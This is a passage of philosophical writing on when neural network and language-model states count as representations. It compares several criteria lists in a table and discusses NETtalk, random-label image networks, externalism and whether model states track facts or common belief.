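Shea's list is one of several. Egan reports five constraints that Ramsey places on a theory of mental representation, and adds four for a theory of content. Harding's proposal for language models, which distinguishes information from use, has a third condition, that the state must be able to misrepresent.

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein give four criteria for counting a model's internal state as something like a belief. The state should usually be accurate where we would expect the model to know the truth, and it should be coherent, so that it does not mark both a statement and its denial as true. The model should also mark truth in the same way across different subjects and use this information to produce its answers.

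In *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask what makes an explanation of a network good. They discuss virtues such as simplicity, unification and being hard to vary, which means that changing the explanation's details would spoil it.

| List | What it assesses | What it adds to Shea's four criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Ramsey | Theories of mental representation | Representations must work somewhat like words or maps, and their contents must matter to what they do. The theory must not find them everywhere, take understanding for granted or reduce them to causal relays. |
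| Egan | Theories of content | Contents must be definite, possibly mistaken, based on non-semantic facts and consistent with scientific practice. |
| Harding | States of a language model | The state must be able to misrepresent. |
| Herrmann and Levinstein | Possible beliefs in a language model | The state must be accurate, coherent and uniform across subjects. |
| Ayonrinde and Jaburi | Explanations of networks | The explanation should be hard to vary, among other virtues. |

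Méloux and colleagues found tens of thousands of explanations for a single small XOR network, so it is particularly useful to also require that an explanation be hard to vary. If we can change an explanation's intermediate steps and it still fits equally well, we have little reason to believe those steps.

A state can pass Shea's test without passing Ramsey's. Suppose that swapping hidden activity in NETtalk showed that the network uses its vowel state, that other trained networks had the same kind of state, and that new vowels got the right sounds because they produced that state. The account would then meet all four of Shea's criteria. But if the state only responded to vowels and passed on their effects, Ramsey could still call it a causal relay.

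Conversely, a hidden state in a network that learned random labels for CIFAR-10 pictures could meet Harding's three conditions by representing "this picture has label 3". The hidden states of these networks carried information about the labels, and the networks used it to give their answers. One of the networks, AlexNet, gave the wrong label to about 90 of its 50,000 training pictures, and these could be cases of misrepresentation. But the hidden state would not meet the generalisation criterion, because the network did no better than chance on new pictures. It is also doubtful that it would meet the sharing criterion, because the later layers of such networks have little in common.

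A telephone directory, for example, represents people's numbers, but we cannot use it to find the number of someone who is not listed. A system that fails the generalisation criterion may therefore still have representations, but we cannot use them to explain success on new cases.

### Where the content comes from

Even if hidden states have contents, those contents may not originate in the network. In Shea's account, a cluster's content depends on what the outputs mean, which the person who trains the network decides. Shea acknowledges that the proposal "does not endow networks with original intentionality", meaning content that does not depend on someone else's interpretation.

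This affects the generalisation criterion, because whether a network generalises correctly depends on what counts as correct, and nothing inside the network determines that. If the makers of the tank network had instead wanted to sort morning photographs from afternoon ones, they could have used the same pictures and ended up with the same weights. But the network would then have succeeded on new photographs, and its hidden states could have represented morning light.

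The surroundings can also affect what counts as a vehicle. Shea imagines a device that receives two groups of shapes. Suppose the first group has two shapes with a total area of 10, and the second has three with a total area of 9. The device cuts each shape in the first group into three pieces and each shape in the second into two, which gives six pieces from each group. It then joins the pieces in pairs, making six shapes with a total area of 19.

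If we count shapes, the device has multiplied 2 by 3, and if we measure areas, it has added 10 and 9. If someone uses it to teach multiplication, each separate shape matters but its exact size does not. If they use it to work out how much ink a pattern needs, only the area matters. Both descriptions are true of the mechanism, but which one identifies the vehicles depends on the task.

Philosophers have tried to explain content without relying on a person's intentions. On one approach, an output means whatever reliably caused it during training. But Shea points out that the modeller chose the training samples, so the content still depends partly on the modeller's intentions. In animals, evolution rather than a modeller could determine what counts as reward or error.

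Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend a broader *externalism* in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021). Externalists hold that what a state or word means depends partly on facts outside the system, such as its history and its connections to other speakers. A person who knows very little about Aristotle can still refer to him by name, because other people have passed the name down. Cappelen and Dever argue that AI systems could have contents in a similar way, once we remove the details that apply only to humans from externalist theories. On this view, examining a network's weights and activity could never be enough to show what it represents.

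Language models make the question harder, because many of them learn mainly from text. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024) that training on text may be enough for a model's words to refer to things, since the words in that text already have histories that connect them to the world. But even if the word "Paris" in a model's output refers to Paris, a particular hidden state may not, so the state's content needs a separate explanation.

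Shea's rule for clusters suggests that, during a model's initial training, its outputs stand for the next token and its hidden states can represent whatever is relevant to which token comes next. Facts about the world are relevant because they affect what people write. The sentence "The capital of France is" usually continues with "Paris" partly because Paris is the capital. But people's beliefs are also relevant, and they affect what people write more directly than the facts do.

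These two possibilities differ when a false belief is common. If many people write that goldfish forget everything after a few seconds, a model trained only to predict text should learn to predict that claim. A state that follows what people tend to write could help the model predict new text and meet all four criteria without representing anything about goldfish.

Further training can change what counts as success for a model. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that training on people's preferences can give a model's internal states functions that involve the world, and that predicting text may sometimes do so too. For example, if people reward true answers about goldfish, a state that follows the facts becomes more useful than one that follows common opinion. It loses that advantage if people reward answers that merely sound true.
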